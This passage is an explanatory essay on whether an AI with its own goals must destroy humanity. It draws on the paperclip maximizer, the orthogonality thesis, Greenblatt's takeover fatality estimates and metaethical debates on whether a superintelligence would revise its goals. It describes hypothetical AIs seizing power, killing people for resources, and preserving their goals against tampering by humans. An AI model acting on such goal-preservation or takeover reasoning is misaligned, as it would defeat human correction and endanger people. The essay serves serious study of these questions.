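# Must an AI with valid goals of its own, incompatible with human goals, destroy humanity?

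## What does the question mean, and what would have to be true for the answer to be yes?

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Philosophers and AI researchers use it to discuss what a very capable machine might do if its only goal were one that people find absurd. In the usual telling, the machine neither hates nor likes humans. It takes control of the Earth, turns the planet and everyone on it into paperclips or paperclip factories, and then spreads into space to find more material.

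Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the paperclip example into print in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He was listing ways in which superintelligence would differ from ordinary technology, and he used paperclips to illustrate that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. It might want to serve people and have no wish to rebel, or it might want something arbitrary and resist every attempt to change that. Later he returned to the example as an accident, in which well-meaning programmers make a mistake when designing the goal system and the machine starts converting first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

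Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the paperclip example on the Extropians mailing list in March 2003, a few months before the conference at which Bostrom presented his paper. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki article edited by Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, credits Yudkowsky with the first mention. It adds that many readers took the example as a warning about giving a machine the wrong instruction. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a different failure, in which people aim the machine at one goal and its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary from outside. Nobody asks for paperclips in his version, so asking for something better would not be enough to prevent the outcome.

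An AI with a worthwhile goal could also kill everyone, though both versions of the paperclip story may suggest otherwise because they pair a pointless goal with human extinction. The wiki entry also describes a machine that eliminates cancer by vaporizing every human, and another that converts all available mass into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture in mathematics. The table sorts goals by worth and by effect. "Valid" here means objectively worth pursuing, as most people would judge it.

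| | Harmless to humans | Lethal to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Valid goal | Proving theorems on a fixed set of computers | Eliminating cancer, where killing every possible patient counts as success |
| Worthless goal | Making 32 paperclips and then stopping for good | Making as many paperclips as possible |

The words "stopping for good" matter because an agent might keep acting after it reaches its goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, noted that an agent wanting exactly 32 paperclips might go on gathering resources to check and recheck its count, if doing so had no downside. The claim that a world devoted to making paperclips would be worthless is also open to dispute. Venkat Arun, a computer scientist, suspects in *Let's make paperclips!* that such a world would be "surprisingly rich", though a reader could agree and still expect to be killed.

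### Final goals, instrumental goals and intelligence

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else, as the paperclip maximizer wants steel to make paperclips. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) describes a final goal as the goal to which an agent fits everything else it does, and stresses that Bostrom only supposes that a superintelligence *could* have final goals this fixed and overwhelming. People are a poor model for such an agent because, as Bostrom allowed in his 2003 paper, a human being with a jumble of competing drives and ideals may have no top goal at all.

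The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom named it in 2012, and by intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

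In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky defends the claim by imagining rich aliens who offer people a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would do the necessary science and remember to eat. A mind can therefore work out which plan yields the most paperclips, and it could do so just as well if it wanted paperclips for their own sake. In the weak form of the thesis, some such agent exists among all possible designs. In the strong form, the agent is also as feasible as its goal and need not be twisted or handicapped in any way.

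Both forms are claims about what is possible. Yudkowsky's version is that "there exists at least one possible agent", and one of his supporting arguments shows how weak that claim is. If a million bits describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and only one of them has to have a given property for it to be true that some possible mind has it. The count does not show which of those minds anyone will build. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, likewise set out to show that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals "can exist". Bostrom also made a claim about likelihood, that simple goals such as counting sand grains would be easier to build into a machine than human values, but this is a conjecture about engineering and needs separate evidence.

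Readers often treat the possibility as a likelihood. Geraschenko (2016) complained that people defend the thesis in a "true-but-useless" form and then rely on a "useful-but-implausible" one. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report a related objection that safety depends on the goals future systems actually have, which human intentions and training methods will constrain. The thesis does refute the claim that a sufficiently clever machine is bound to be kind, but it cannot support the claim that such a machine is bound, or even likely, to be lethal.

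Yudkowsky means the thesis as a description of possible minds, and he denies that it favours paperclips or supports moral relativism. The thesis therefore doesn't imply that all goals are equally good, and it leaves open how much an AI's goals are worth.

### Five senses of "valid"

Calling a goal valid means that it passes some test of worth, and people have at least five tests in mind. The least demanding is coherence, which requires that the goal not contradict itself. Wanting paperclips passes easily, whereas wanting the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd, Yudkowsky's example, fails. Another test is intelligibility, which requires that humans can grasp what the goal is and see how anyone could care about it. Wanting paperclips only partly passes this test, because everyone understands the aim but hardly anyone sees its appeal.

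A goal can also be rational for its holder, meaning that having it involves no mistake of reason. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still plan superbly, so irrational goals need not make an agent less effective.

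Moral realists think that goals can be objectively worth pursuing, whatever anyone wants. On this view, a goal could be coherent, intelligible and dear to its holder and still not be worth pursuing. In the remaining sense, a valid goal is one entitled to respect from others. Collecting beer mats may have no objective value, but a collector's neighbours still have reason not to burn his collection, because it matters to him and he matters. An AI's goals could earn respect in the same way only if the AI had some moral status. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, treat the moral status of machines and the harm they might do to humans as separate questions. A machine might be gentle or might kill everyone, whether or not it had moral status.

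None of the five is a forecast. They should be kept separate from predictions because, as Bostrom points out, a system may fail every standard of moral or rational justification and still be very powerful.

### Three grades of "incompatible"

Goals are incompatible when they cannot all be fully satisfied. People also use the word more loosely, for goals that are merely different. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes two people, one who wants all things to be red and one who wants all things to be cubes. A universe of red cubes would satisfy both. But if each project could fail for lack of energy, they become rivals for resources, even though neither objects to what the other wants. If the second person instead wanted everything to be blue, their goals would be strictly opposed, because every success for one would be a failure for the other.

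Even strictly opposed goals need not be deadly. If an AI wants a certain mountaintop bare and a climbing club wants a flag on it, the worst that has to happen is that the club goes without its flag. Grace also points out that humans probably differ in their values even after long reflection, so some distance between an AI's values and any one person's may be no worse than the distance between two people's. As she says, the question is how much distance is too much, and nobody knows the answer.

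### From loss of control to the conversion of everything

"Destroying humanity" also covers a range of outcomes. The mildest is takeover, in which AIs gain effectively all power against human wishes. People might live on, comfortably or not, with no say in what happens to them. Mass death is more severe, followed by extinction, the death of every human. The most extreme outcome is the conversion of all reachable matter, which Bostrom pictures as a sphere of machinery growing outward from the home planet at some fraction of the speed of light.

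These outcomes do not always happen in that order. An engineered plague could end humanity and leave the planet otherwise untouched, while an AI that dismantled most of the solar system might keep some people alive in a shelter. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raises the latter possibility in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If AIs that defy their developers' intentions took over, he guesses that about half of the people then living would die, on average across scenarios, and that the probability of extinction would be around 25%. He counts as dead anyone whose mind the AIs rewrite beyond recognition without consent, and counts as extinction only what takeover causes within 300 years. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and the figures are best read as one informed person's guess. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects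 either relatively few deaths or extinction, rather than something in between. Both men treat takeover and extinction as different events, and so does *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses extinction separately within a broader set of catastrophic outcomes.

The question also covers only destruction that results from the AI's own goals. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch, 2025) sorts possible killings of all humans into unintended ones and those intended by a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. The taxonomy includes a government that uses obedient machines to exterminate people, but that case falls outside the question.

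### What follows from incompatibility alone

If an AI's goals and humanity's goals are strictly incompatible, no possible course of events completely satisfies both. This logically implies only that at least one side does not get everything it wants. It could be the AI, or it could be both, as when two farmers split a field that each wanted whole.

Human destruction is certain only if two further conditions hold. Every outcome that fully satisfies the AI's goal must be one without humans, and the AI must fully succeed. The goal "no humans anywhere" meets the first condition explicitly. An AI might actively want people dead, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in its training. Greenblatt thinks such AIs are unlikely, and puts the chance that this motive causes extinction after a takeover at about 4%.

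A goal can also exclude humans without mentioning them. In Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer*, the agent's utility, the score by which it ranks outcomes, is proportional to the sum of all the paperclips' lifetimes. A higher total is always better, and the highest one that physics permits presumably leaves no atoms for people. The paperclip maximizer therefore comes very close to meeting the first condition. It can still fail the second, because an agent picks the best action available to it, and the outcome may fall well short of the best imaginable world. If other powers stood in its way, its best available plan might leave humans alone.

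For every other goal, incompatibility with human goals means the AI must destroy humanity only if further premises are true. Whether any AI will be able to destroy humanity is a separate dispute. Assuming this one is able to, the following would also have to be true.

1. The AI keeps its goal. If it came to reject paperclips on reflection, the goal it started with would be no guide to how it treats people.
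2. The goal gives it reason to gain power and resources. Many goals do, according to the thesis of instrumental convergence, but as Bales and colleagues note, a goal of doing nothing gives little use for either.
3. Its appetite reaches what humans need in order to live. An AI that is easily satisfied, or that cares only about the near future, might never get that far.
4. It gives humans too little weight to pay for sparing them. Complete indifference, which means giving no weight for or against what happens to humans, would be enough to make this true. A slight concern for human survival could make it false if sparing people were cheap.
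5. No bargain suits it better. Humans, or someone else who cares about them, might offer the AI more for leaving them alive than it would gain by killing them.

The third premise is easier to meet than it may look. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, or *ARCHES* (2020), argues that humans could not survive in most possible future states of the Earth, because they depend on many physical, chemical and biological conditions staying within limits. A machine that reshapes the planet for its own purposes, without trying to protect those conditions, is likely to push one of them past its limits even if it doesn't intend to harm anyone. Humans could also die because they are in the way. Bostrom remarks that they might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources. Greenblatt adds that killing large numbers of people could help a takeover succeed, and in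 that case people might die before the AI had any use for their land or air.

Other lists of premises start earlier and often stop short of extinction. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) compares its own claims with those of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. His begin with whether it will become possible to build highly capable, goal-pursuing AI, and end at existential catastrophe. That term can cover a permanent loss of human power with the humans still alive. Grace reconstructs the usual case in three steps: superhuman AIs will have goals, those goals will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and the AIs will be able to get their way. The five premises above expand on only the part of her second step that concerns survival, and leave out much else that people could lose.

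Bostrom's warning is conditional. He says the behaviour of an agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi would "instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect more digits from destroying the human species than from continuing to cooperate. The goal of calculating pi does not determine which option the agent would expect to produce more digits.

"Must" is therefore a strong claim. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The 80% is invented, and deaths during the takeover itself would make destruction more likely than this. But destruction can be less likely than not even if each premise is probable. The calculation also covers only one AI with one goal. If many powerful AIs pursued different goals, one of them might be enough to kill everyone even if most spared humanity,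 unless the others stopped it.

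## Can a goal that humans cannot understand or share be valid?

Understanding a goal is different from sharing it. The paperclip maximizer's goal is easy to understand, but hardly anyone shares it. Someone may also be glad that mathematicians are working on a problem without understanding what they are trying to prove. People might therefore object to an alien goal because they don't share it, because they can't understand it, or for both reasons.

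### Understanding a goal

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that knowing what a person wants is only part of understanding the desire. In her best-known example, someone says he wants a saucer of mud. His listener knows exactly what would satisfy him but will still ask what he wants it for. If he means to pot a seedling, the listener understands. If he answers that he wants it for nothing and merely happens to want it, the listener still does not understand. Anscombe thought such an answer was nonsense, even though philosophers had taught that anything at all can be an object of desire.

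*On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) explains that her condition has two parts. The person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good", and that good must really be one of the forms that good can take. He can still be wrong about whether the thing he wants will provide it. A shipwrecked man who drinks seawater to quench his thirst is mistaken about seawater, but everyone can see the good he was after.

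Gosling's *Desirability Characterisations* examines the related claim that repeatedly asking "Why do you want that?" must lead to an answer that makes it pointless to ask again. A woman wants her keys so that she can drive to the coast, and she wants to go to the coast because swimming there is pleasant. It would be pointless to ask why she wants something pleasant. The paperclip maximizer could answer the early questions just as well. It wants the mine for the ore, the ore for steel and the steel for paperclips. Asked why it wants paperclips, it could only repeat that it does. By Anscombe's test, its final goal is therefore unintelligible, even though its plans for achieving that goal are intelligible.

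The test may be too strict. Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher, imagined a person who wants there to be parsley on the moon only because he likes the idea. Most people can make sense of that. If liking the idea is enough, almost any goal could pass the test, including making paperclips, for an agent that liked the idea. The test also concerns what counts as wanting. Someone might conclude from it that the machine does not, strictly speaking, want paperclips, but its factories would still make them.

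The American philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that a mind could have goals at all if nobody could ever interpret it. To credit a creature with a goal is to explain its behaviour as sensible, given what it believes and wants. If no combination of beliefs and aims ever makes sense of what the creature does, an observer has no more reason to say it has goals than to say a storm does.

Few alien goals would have to be that opaque. Suppose a machine arranges asteroids into patterns, repairs any that drift and defends them against interference. Observers could tell that it wanted to keep the patterns, and could predict what would provoke it, even if they never found out what the patterns had in common. The machine would have a goal by Davidson's test. They couldn't tell whether it passed Anscombe's test, because it might see some real good in the patterns that humans cannot grasp.

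Human failure to understand a goal is therefore no evidence that the goal is either worthless or profound. A dog cannot understand why its owner stares at a book for hours, but reading is still worthwhile. The asteroid patterns might have a value beyond human understanding, or they might be as worthless a goal as making endless paperclips. If the machine assured people that its patterns were supremely valuable, they could not check the claim and would have no good reason to believe it.

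### Can reason condemn a final goal?

People who understand the goal of making paperclips but find it worthless may think that a machine with that goal has made a mistake. The classic argument that it need not have made one comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*. He argued that reason discovers truths about how ideas relate to one another, as in arithmetic, or about causes and effects, and that neither kind of truth motivates anyone who does not already care about something. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts.

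Wants, which Hume called passions, are neither true nor false, because they do not represent anything. Being angry no more represents the world than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. Only something that represents the world can conflict with the truth, so a passion by itself cannot conflict with reason.

Hume thought a want could be contrary to reason in only two cases, both of which depend on a false belief. A person may want a fruit because he wrongly thinks it delicious, and he stops wanting it when he learns better. Or he may choose means that will not achieve his end. If he has made neither mistake, we cannot use reason to justify or condemn his want. Hume gave a deliberately shocking example, writing that it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger.

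On this account, we could call the paperclip maximizer irrational for using brittle wire, or for making paperclips in the false belief that they feel joy. If it has made no such mistake, its goal is valid only in the weak sense that it doesn't conflict with reason, though reason doesn't support it either.

The argument does not show that all goals are equally good. *Hume's Reasons* (2007) separates its claim that reason cannot cause action without help from the passions from its claim that it is improper to judge actions by how reasonable they are. According to the article, the first does not entail the second, and Hume's commitment to the second is very weak. He also thought that people often mistake calm passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, for reason. Someone appalled by the paperclip maximizer may be expressing one of these passions, and she would be making no mistake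 of reason either.

Hume's argument requires final wants to be more like thirst than like opinions. Anscombe's condition casts doubt on this. If wanting something involves seeing it as good in some way, then a want represents its object and could represent it wrongly.

### What is good for someone who wants only one thing?

A goal that reason does not support might still be good for whoever has it. In *A Theory of Justice*, the American political philosopher John Rawls (1999) defined a person's good in terms of the plan of life that the person would choose after careful deliberation, if he foresaw the future accurately and could imagine it fully. The definition does not list any worthwhile activities.

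To show how much this leaves open, Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is otherwise intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls wrote that we would first try other explanations, such as that the man acquired an aversion to human company early in life and counts grass to avoid people. But if he really can enjoy nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, then a plan centred on counting grass is rational for him, and counting grass is his good.

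Rawls said we would be surprised to find such a person. He thought that people enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy an activity more as it becomes more complex, so someone who can play both chess and checkers generally prefers chess. He called this the Aristotelian Principle and treated it as a fact about human psychology. His definition of a person's good does not depend on it, so a mind with pleasures quite unlike human ones could have a good of its own.

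Rawls's grass counter is an imperfect comparison for the paperclip maximizer. The man enjoys counting, whereas a machine might pursue paperclips without enjoying anything, and it would then be unclear whether anything could be good *for* it. Rawls also assumed that nobody could feasibly change the man, but an AI's developers might be able to retrain it.

Rawls also distinguished a person's good from moral worth, and required rational plans to respect the principles of justice. The man in his example may spend his afternoons counting grass in the park, but the example doesn't entitle him to demolish his neighbours' houses for more lawn. Whether a machine with a good of its own could have any claim against humans is a further question.

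Sharon Street, an American philosopher and constructivist, applies similar reasoning to claims about what an agent ought to do. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) describe constructivists as holding that such claims are true because of the agent's own practical commitments. Suppose Ann values counting grass above everything else. If a calculator would help her count, on this view she has a reason to buy one.

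Ann can still be wrong about her own reasons. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, raises five objections to Street's theory but notes that the theory is meant to allow for such mistakes. Ann might think a calculator would be no use to her, or overlook how much she values her sister. But if all her values fit together and counting grass comes first, then on Street's view she is making no mistake about what matters. Street calls people like Ann "ideally coherent eccentrics".

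Anyone who disagrees has to explain what mistake Ann is making. If the critic appeals to something Ann already values, then her values conflict, and Street can agree that she is mistaken. If the critic appeals to something Ann does not value, Street can ask why it should have any authority over her.

The drawback is that, by the same reasoning, an ideally coherent Caligula who values torturing people for fun would have a reason to torture them. Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who follows Immanuel Kant, avoids this conclusion by arguing that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to Kant's Categorical Imperative, the rule that one should act only on principles that one could will everyone to follow. If she is right, a paperclip maximizer that acts for reasons is inconsistent, even if its plans fit together. Street denies that practical reasoning by itself commits anyone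 to substantive moral conclusions.

Critics also object that, under Street's theory, people whose values conflict may have no reason to do anything in some situations. Most people have conflicting values. A machine with only one goal would not have this problem, so under the theory it might have clearer reasons to act than humans do.

### Preferences that may be irrational however coherent

Parfit thought that Hume's followers accepted too many preferences as rational. He imagined a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over milder pain on another day. No false belief explains this preference. The man knows how much pain he is choosing, that he will feel it, and that Tuesday is only a conventional part of the calendar. Parfit argued that the preference is irrational because the day of the week gives the man no reason to choose the worse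 pain.

Some of Parfit's other examples are closer to ordinary life. One man cares greatly about people who live within a mile of his home and very little about anyone farther away. Another cares half as much about what happens to him more than a year from now, so he would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks of pain in eleven. Many people care more about their own community or the near future, but Parfit objected to the sharp, arbitrary cutoffs at a mile and a year.

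Street defended the Tuesday man in a paper. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post, describes her point that on one reading the man's earlier selves plot to make his Tuesday self suffer. Parfit's man fits that reading, since he minds pain in the normal way once Tuesday comes. A constructivist can therefore say that the man looks irrational because his preferences conflict over time, and that no outside standard is needed to criticise him. Rawls could object on similar grounds, since he held that a person at one time must not be able to complain about what the same person did at another.

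The paperclip maximizer has no such conflict. It always wants the same thing and would never regret the paperclips it made earlier. A critic must therefore rely on Parfit's broader claim that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting.

Parfit applied this claim sparingly. He thought that liking or hating cold showers could not be irrational, and he called Nagel's wish for parsley on the moon an excellent whim. By that standard, a machine that wanted a few paperclips might be merely eccentric. The maximizer, however, would let any number of people suffer for one more paperclip. That preference is much closer to preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, and Parfit suggested that such a preference may give whoever has it no reason to act on it.

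An AI's indifference to people might not be irrational. Parfit wrote that having no concern for others, though deplorable, may not be irrational. He left open the stronger view that rationality requires everyone to care about morality and the needs of others.

A follower of Hume can reply that people recoil from these examples because of how humans feel, and that their reaction does not show that the Tuesday man is making an error. Another reply is that nobody who knew the facts and thought clearly would have such preferences. Parfit answered that if "thinking clearly" excludes them by definition, anyone who gives this reply concedes his point. If the reply is a prediction, it might be false. The paperclip maximizer makes the prediction look especially doubtful, since its designers might build a clear-thinking machine whose wants are nothing like a human's.

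In a 2020 survey cited in Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, about 65% of metaethicists, philosophers who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 26% towards anti-realism. The question was about morality in general, so the result does not show how many would call the Tuesday man irrational. It also does not show whether an AI that knew the moral truth would act on it.

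### Pebble heaps and the meaning of "right"

An agent might pursue its goal without error and still be doing something unrelated to what humans mean by "right". *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a story about a species that cares above all about building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. Its members agree that heaps of 23 and 29 are correct and that a heap of 8 is not, but they cannot explain why. A leader called Biko once declared a heap of 91 correct, and his people took centuries to reject it. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

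Readers can find the pattern that the pebble-sorters miss, which is that a correct heap has a prime number of pebbles. Biko's heap of 91 is incorrect because 91 is 7 × 13, and a heap of 1,957 is incorrect because 1,957 is 19 × 103. One reader commented that he had not noticed the primes until someone else mentioned them. He then fully understood the goal, but he had gained no reason to share it. Another commenter on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* points out that a person can see that a heap of 8 is incorrect without devoting a life to sorting pebbles.

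The story suggests that the pebble-sorters' word "correct" and the human word "right" refer to different things. "Correct" refers to being prime, and "right" refers to a complicated mixture of things such as happiness, fairness and kindness. When the pebble-sorters build a heap of 101, they are not reasoning badly or making a mistake about what is right, because they are asking a different question. On this view, Biko's declaration could not make a heap of 91 correct, and cruelty is wrong regardless of what pebble-sorters care about. The paperclip maximizer may reason flawlessly about how to make paperclips and still do wrong when it kills people for their atoms.

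A commenter on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* objects that nothing singles out being prime as the standard to use. Someone could say the same about human morality. A pebble-sorter might agree that kindness is right, just as a human agrees that 91 is not prime, and then go back to sorting pebbles. Parfit's followers would want a reason for kindness that applied to the pebble-sorters too. A defender of the view can answer that anyone who asks which standard is better is already using some standard to compare them, so a completely neutral choice is impossible.

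### Verdicts on a coherent paperclip maximizer

A hypothetical machine ranks outcomes only by how many paperclips they contain. It has no false beliefs, chooses its means well and never changes its mind. The table shows how the arguments apply to its goal.

| Sense of "valid" | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | The goal ranks outcomes consistently | Korsgaard: anyone who acts for reasons is also committed to morality |
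| Intelligible | Davidson: the machine's behaviour makes sense, given its goal | Anscombe: it can name nothing good about paperclips |
| Rational for its holder | Street: the goal fits everything the machine values. Hume: reason cannot condemn it, though reason cannot support it either | Parfit's test: a paperclip gives no reason to prefer it to everything else |
| Objectively worth pursuing | None of these positions gives any support | Parfit's test: it is not worth wanting at such a cost. Street: no goal has worth independent of what agents value. Yudkowsky: it is not what "right" means |
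| Entitled to respect from others | Rawls: making paperclips could be the machine's good, if it can have one | Rawls: justice would still limit how it pursued that good |

None of these positions implies that all goals are equally good. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, infer that all goals are equally good from Bostrom's remark that machines could have goals as bizarre as counting grains of sand. Street's position comes closest to this, but even she could say that maximizing paperclips would be a terrible goal for a typical human, given what humans value.

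Müller and Cannon also argue that a person brought up to count sand could reflect on the goal and revise it. Street can say that she revised it because she noticed how much sand-counting interfered with other things she valued, and Parfit can say that she realised it was not worth wanting. Only Parfit's explanation could apply to an agent that values nothing else, such as the paperclip maximizer.

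We can't yet tell from these verdicts whether humans would survive. Rawls's grass-counter has a goal that hardly anyone shares, but he lives peacefully among other people and solves their mathematical problems. The pebble-sorters all want correct heaps, yet they fought a nuclear war over which heaps were correct.

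## Would a superintelligence give up a goal that is not worth pursuing?

A paperclip maximizer clever enough to outwit humanity might also be clever enough to see that paperclips are not worth so much. If it then gave up its goal, it would no longer have that reason to harm anyone, even if the goal had been incompatible with human goals. The argument that it would give up its goal has three steps.

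1. There are moral truths, such as that it is wrong to kill everyone for the sake of paperclips.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. It would then act on them.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he doubts that all three steps hold but does not rule it out. Most metaethicists in the 2020 survey favoured the first step, moral realism. On the second, Dung notes that the view that nobody can know moral truths plays only a minor part in current debates. If humans can find such truths, a superintelligence presumably could too, but the third step is harder to defend.

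### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Philosophers disagree about whether a man could sincerely judge that he ought to visit his lonely uncle and yet feel no inclination to go. Moral internalists think this is impossible, because anyone who sincerely makes such a judgement is at least somewhat motivated to act on it, even if he ends up staying at home. Moral externalists think it is possible, because the judgement motivates him only if he also has some relevant desire, such as wanting to be a good nephew.

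If externalists are right, a superintelligence could know every moral truth and care about none of them. It would behave well only if something else, such as its training, had made it want to be moral. The hopeful argument therefore relies on internalism. In the survey, about 41% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism and about 45% towards externalism. If people's views on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% would favour both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung expects the true share to be lower, because realists are more likely than others to be externalists. The popularity of these views is only weak evidence that they are true.

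Many internalists also defend a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other motives can override the moral one. A paperclip maximizer might not be psychologically normal, and its desire for paperclips might override any moral motive it had.

Dung argues that even the strongest internalism would not protect anyone. He considers amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well but are unmoved by it. One might be a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice but never feels any need to follow it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a professor could exist, only that she sincerely judges that she ought to do what she recommends. She may be using "ought" to report what other people call right. In the same way, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone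 to make paperclips. A strong internalist would conclude that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, but that would not stop it from killing people.

A defender of the hopeful argument could object that such a machine would lack some moral knowledge, whereas a superintelligence would know everything humans can know. But the machine could predict exactly which acts a well-informed moral judge would condemn, and explain why. On the strong internalist view, it lacks a motive, so the defender would have to show that intelligence supplies one. Kant thought that greater rationality brought both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. Korsgaard's argument would support him if it worked, but Street and many others reject it.

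### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon think the usual argument that AI could cause a catastrophe contains a flaw. In their reconstruction, the premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses a risk to humanity's existence.

They accept both premises, but only with a different meaning of "intelligence" in each. The AI that escapes human control has general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. The argument is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two different senses.

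Müller and Cannon compare the two abilities to those of a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep deciding what the problem is and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. They point out that existing Go programs play better than any human but threaten nobody, because the programs never consider anything beyond the board. A machine that took over the world would have to think more like the general, and they see no reason why it would then be unable to question its own goal.

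Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with an imagined, vastly improved Go program. People who fear AI expect the program to work out that it could win by bribing its opponent, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they do not expect it to conclude that stabbing people hurts them and should therefore be avoided, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon call the line between these two sets of conclusions arbitrary.

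The example of the general does not quite support them, because when she gives up a battle to win the war, she revises an instrumental goal and keeps the final one. A Go program could consider bribery, electricity and human psychology and still have winning at Go as its final goal. Thinking widely about means requires a broad view of the world, but it doesn't obviously require a willingness to change one's ends.

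### Four ways to keep a bad goal

Müller and Cannon list four reasons why an intelligent agent might stick to a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able but not inclined to. It might reflect on them and never revise them. Or it might revise them and fail to act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reject all four because humans sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

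Häggström agrees that two of the four fail. A superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do any kind of thinking that humans can. It would also act on its goals, because researchers use "goal" to mean what an AI acts to achieve, so a machine that claims to have given up making paperclips but keeps making them still has the same goal.

He leaves open how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal. Humans seem to step back and examine their lives more than other animals do, so a more intelligent being might do so even more, though he calls this a wild extrapolation. The answer may depend on how people design the machine.

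His main reply is that a superintelligence would usually reflect on its goal and keep it. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximizer to wonder whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and because it has not changed its goal yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. Keeping its current goal will almost always lead to more paperclips, so it does.

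Häggström uses the same reasoning to answer the complaint about the Go program. A thought can be accessible to an AI in the sense that the AI can consider it, or in the stronger sense that the AI can come to believe it. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it will not believe this, because the claim is false. It can also consider whether killing everyone has "negative utility". If that means winning fewer games of Go, the claim is false as long as the superintelligence would win just as many games after killing everyone. If it means increasing suffering, the superintelligence can agree that the claim is true and still not care.

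People seem to change their final goals, so defenders of this reply must explain why an AI would be different. Häggström suggests that people try out one aim after another because they don't clearly know what they ultimately want, if they ultimately want anything. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. But this leaves out a good deal. Hunger strikers, for example, still feel hungry but refuse food for the sake of something they value more, and they may have come to value it through reflection.

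Patrik Lindenfors, an evolutionary biologist, asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer could not recognise a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its goal would have been to make paperclips only until it found something better. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because he had assumed that a highly intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal, which is the point in dispute.

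The exchange nevertheless weakens Müller and Cannon's objection. A machine whose final goal was fixed in this way could have general intelligence, understand ethics and still use everything it knew to make paperclips. Müller and Cannon have not shown that such a machine is impossible, though Häggström has not shown that the machines people build will be like this.

### Must a rational agent protect its goal?

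Häggström's reply relies on goal preservation, the idea that an agent has an instrumental reason to stop its final goal from changing. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that a rational paperclip maximizer would by default want to prevent anyone from tampering with its goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory and found that even an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that preserve them, which makes goal preservation more likely but not certain.

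Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). People who predict what any superintelligence would do usually assume only that it is means-rational. Such an agent must take suitable means to the goals it has. Once it abandons a goal, it no longer has that goal, so failing to pursue it is not means-irrational.

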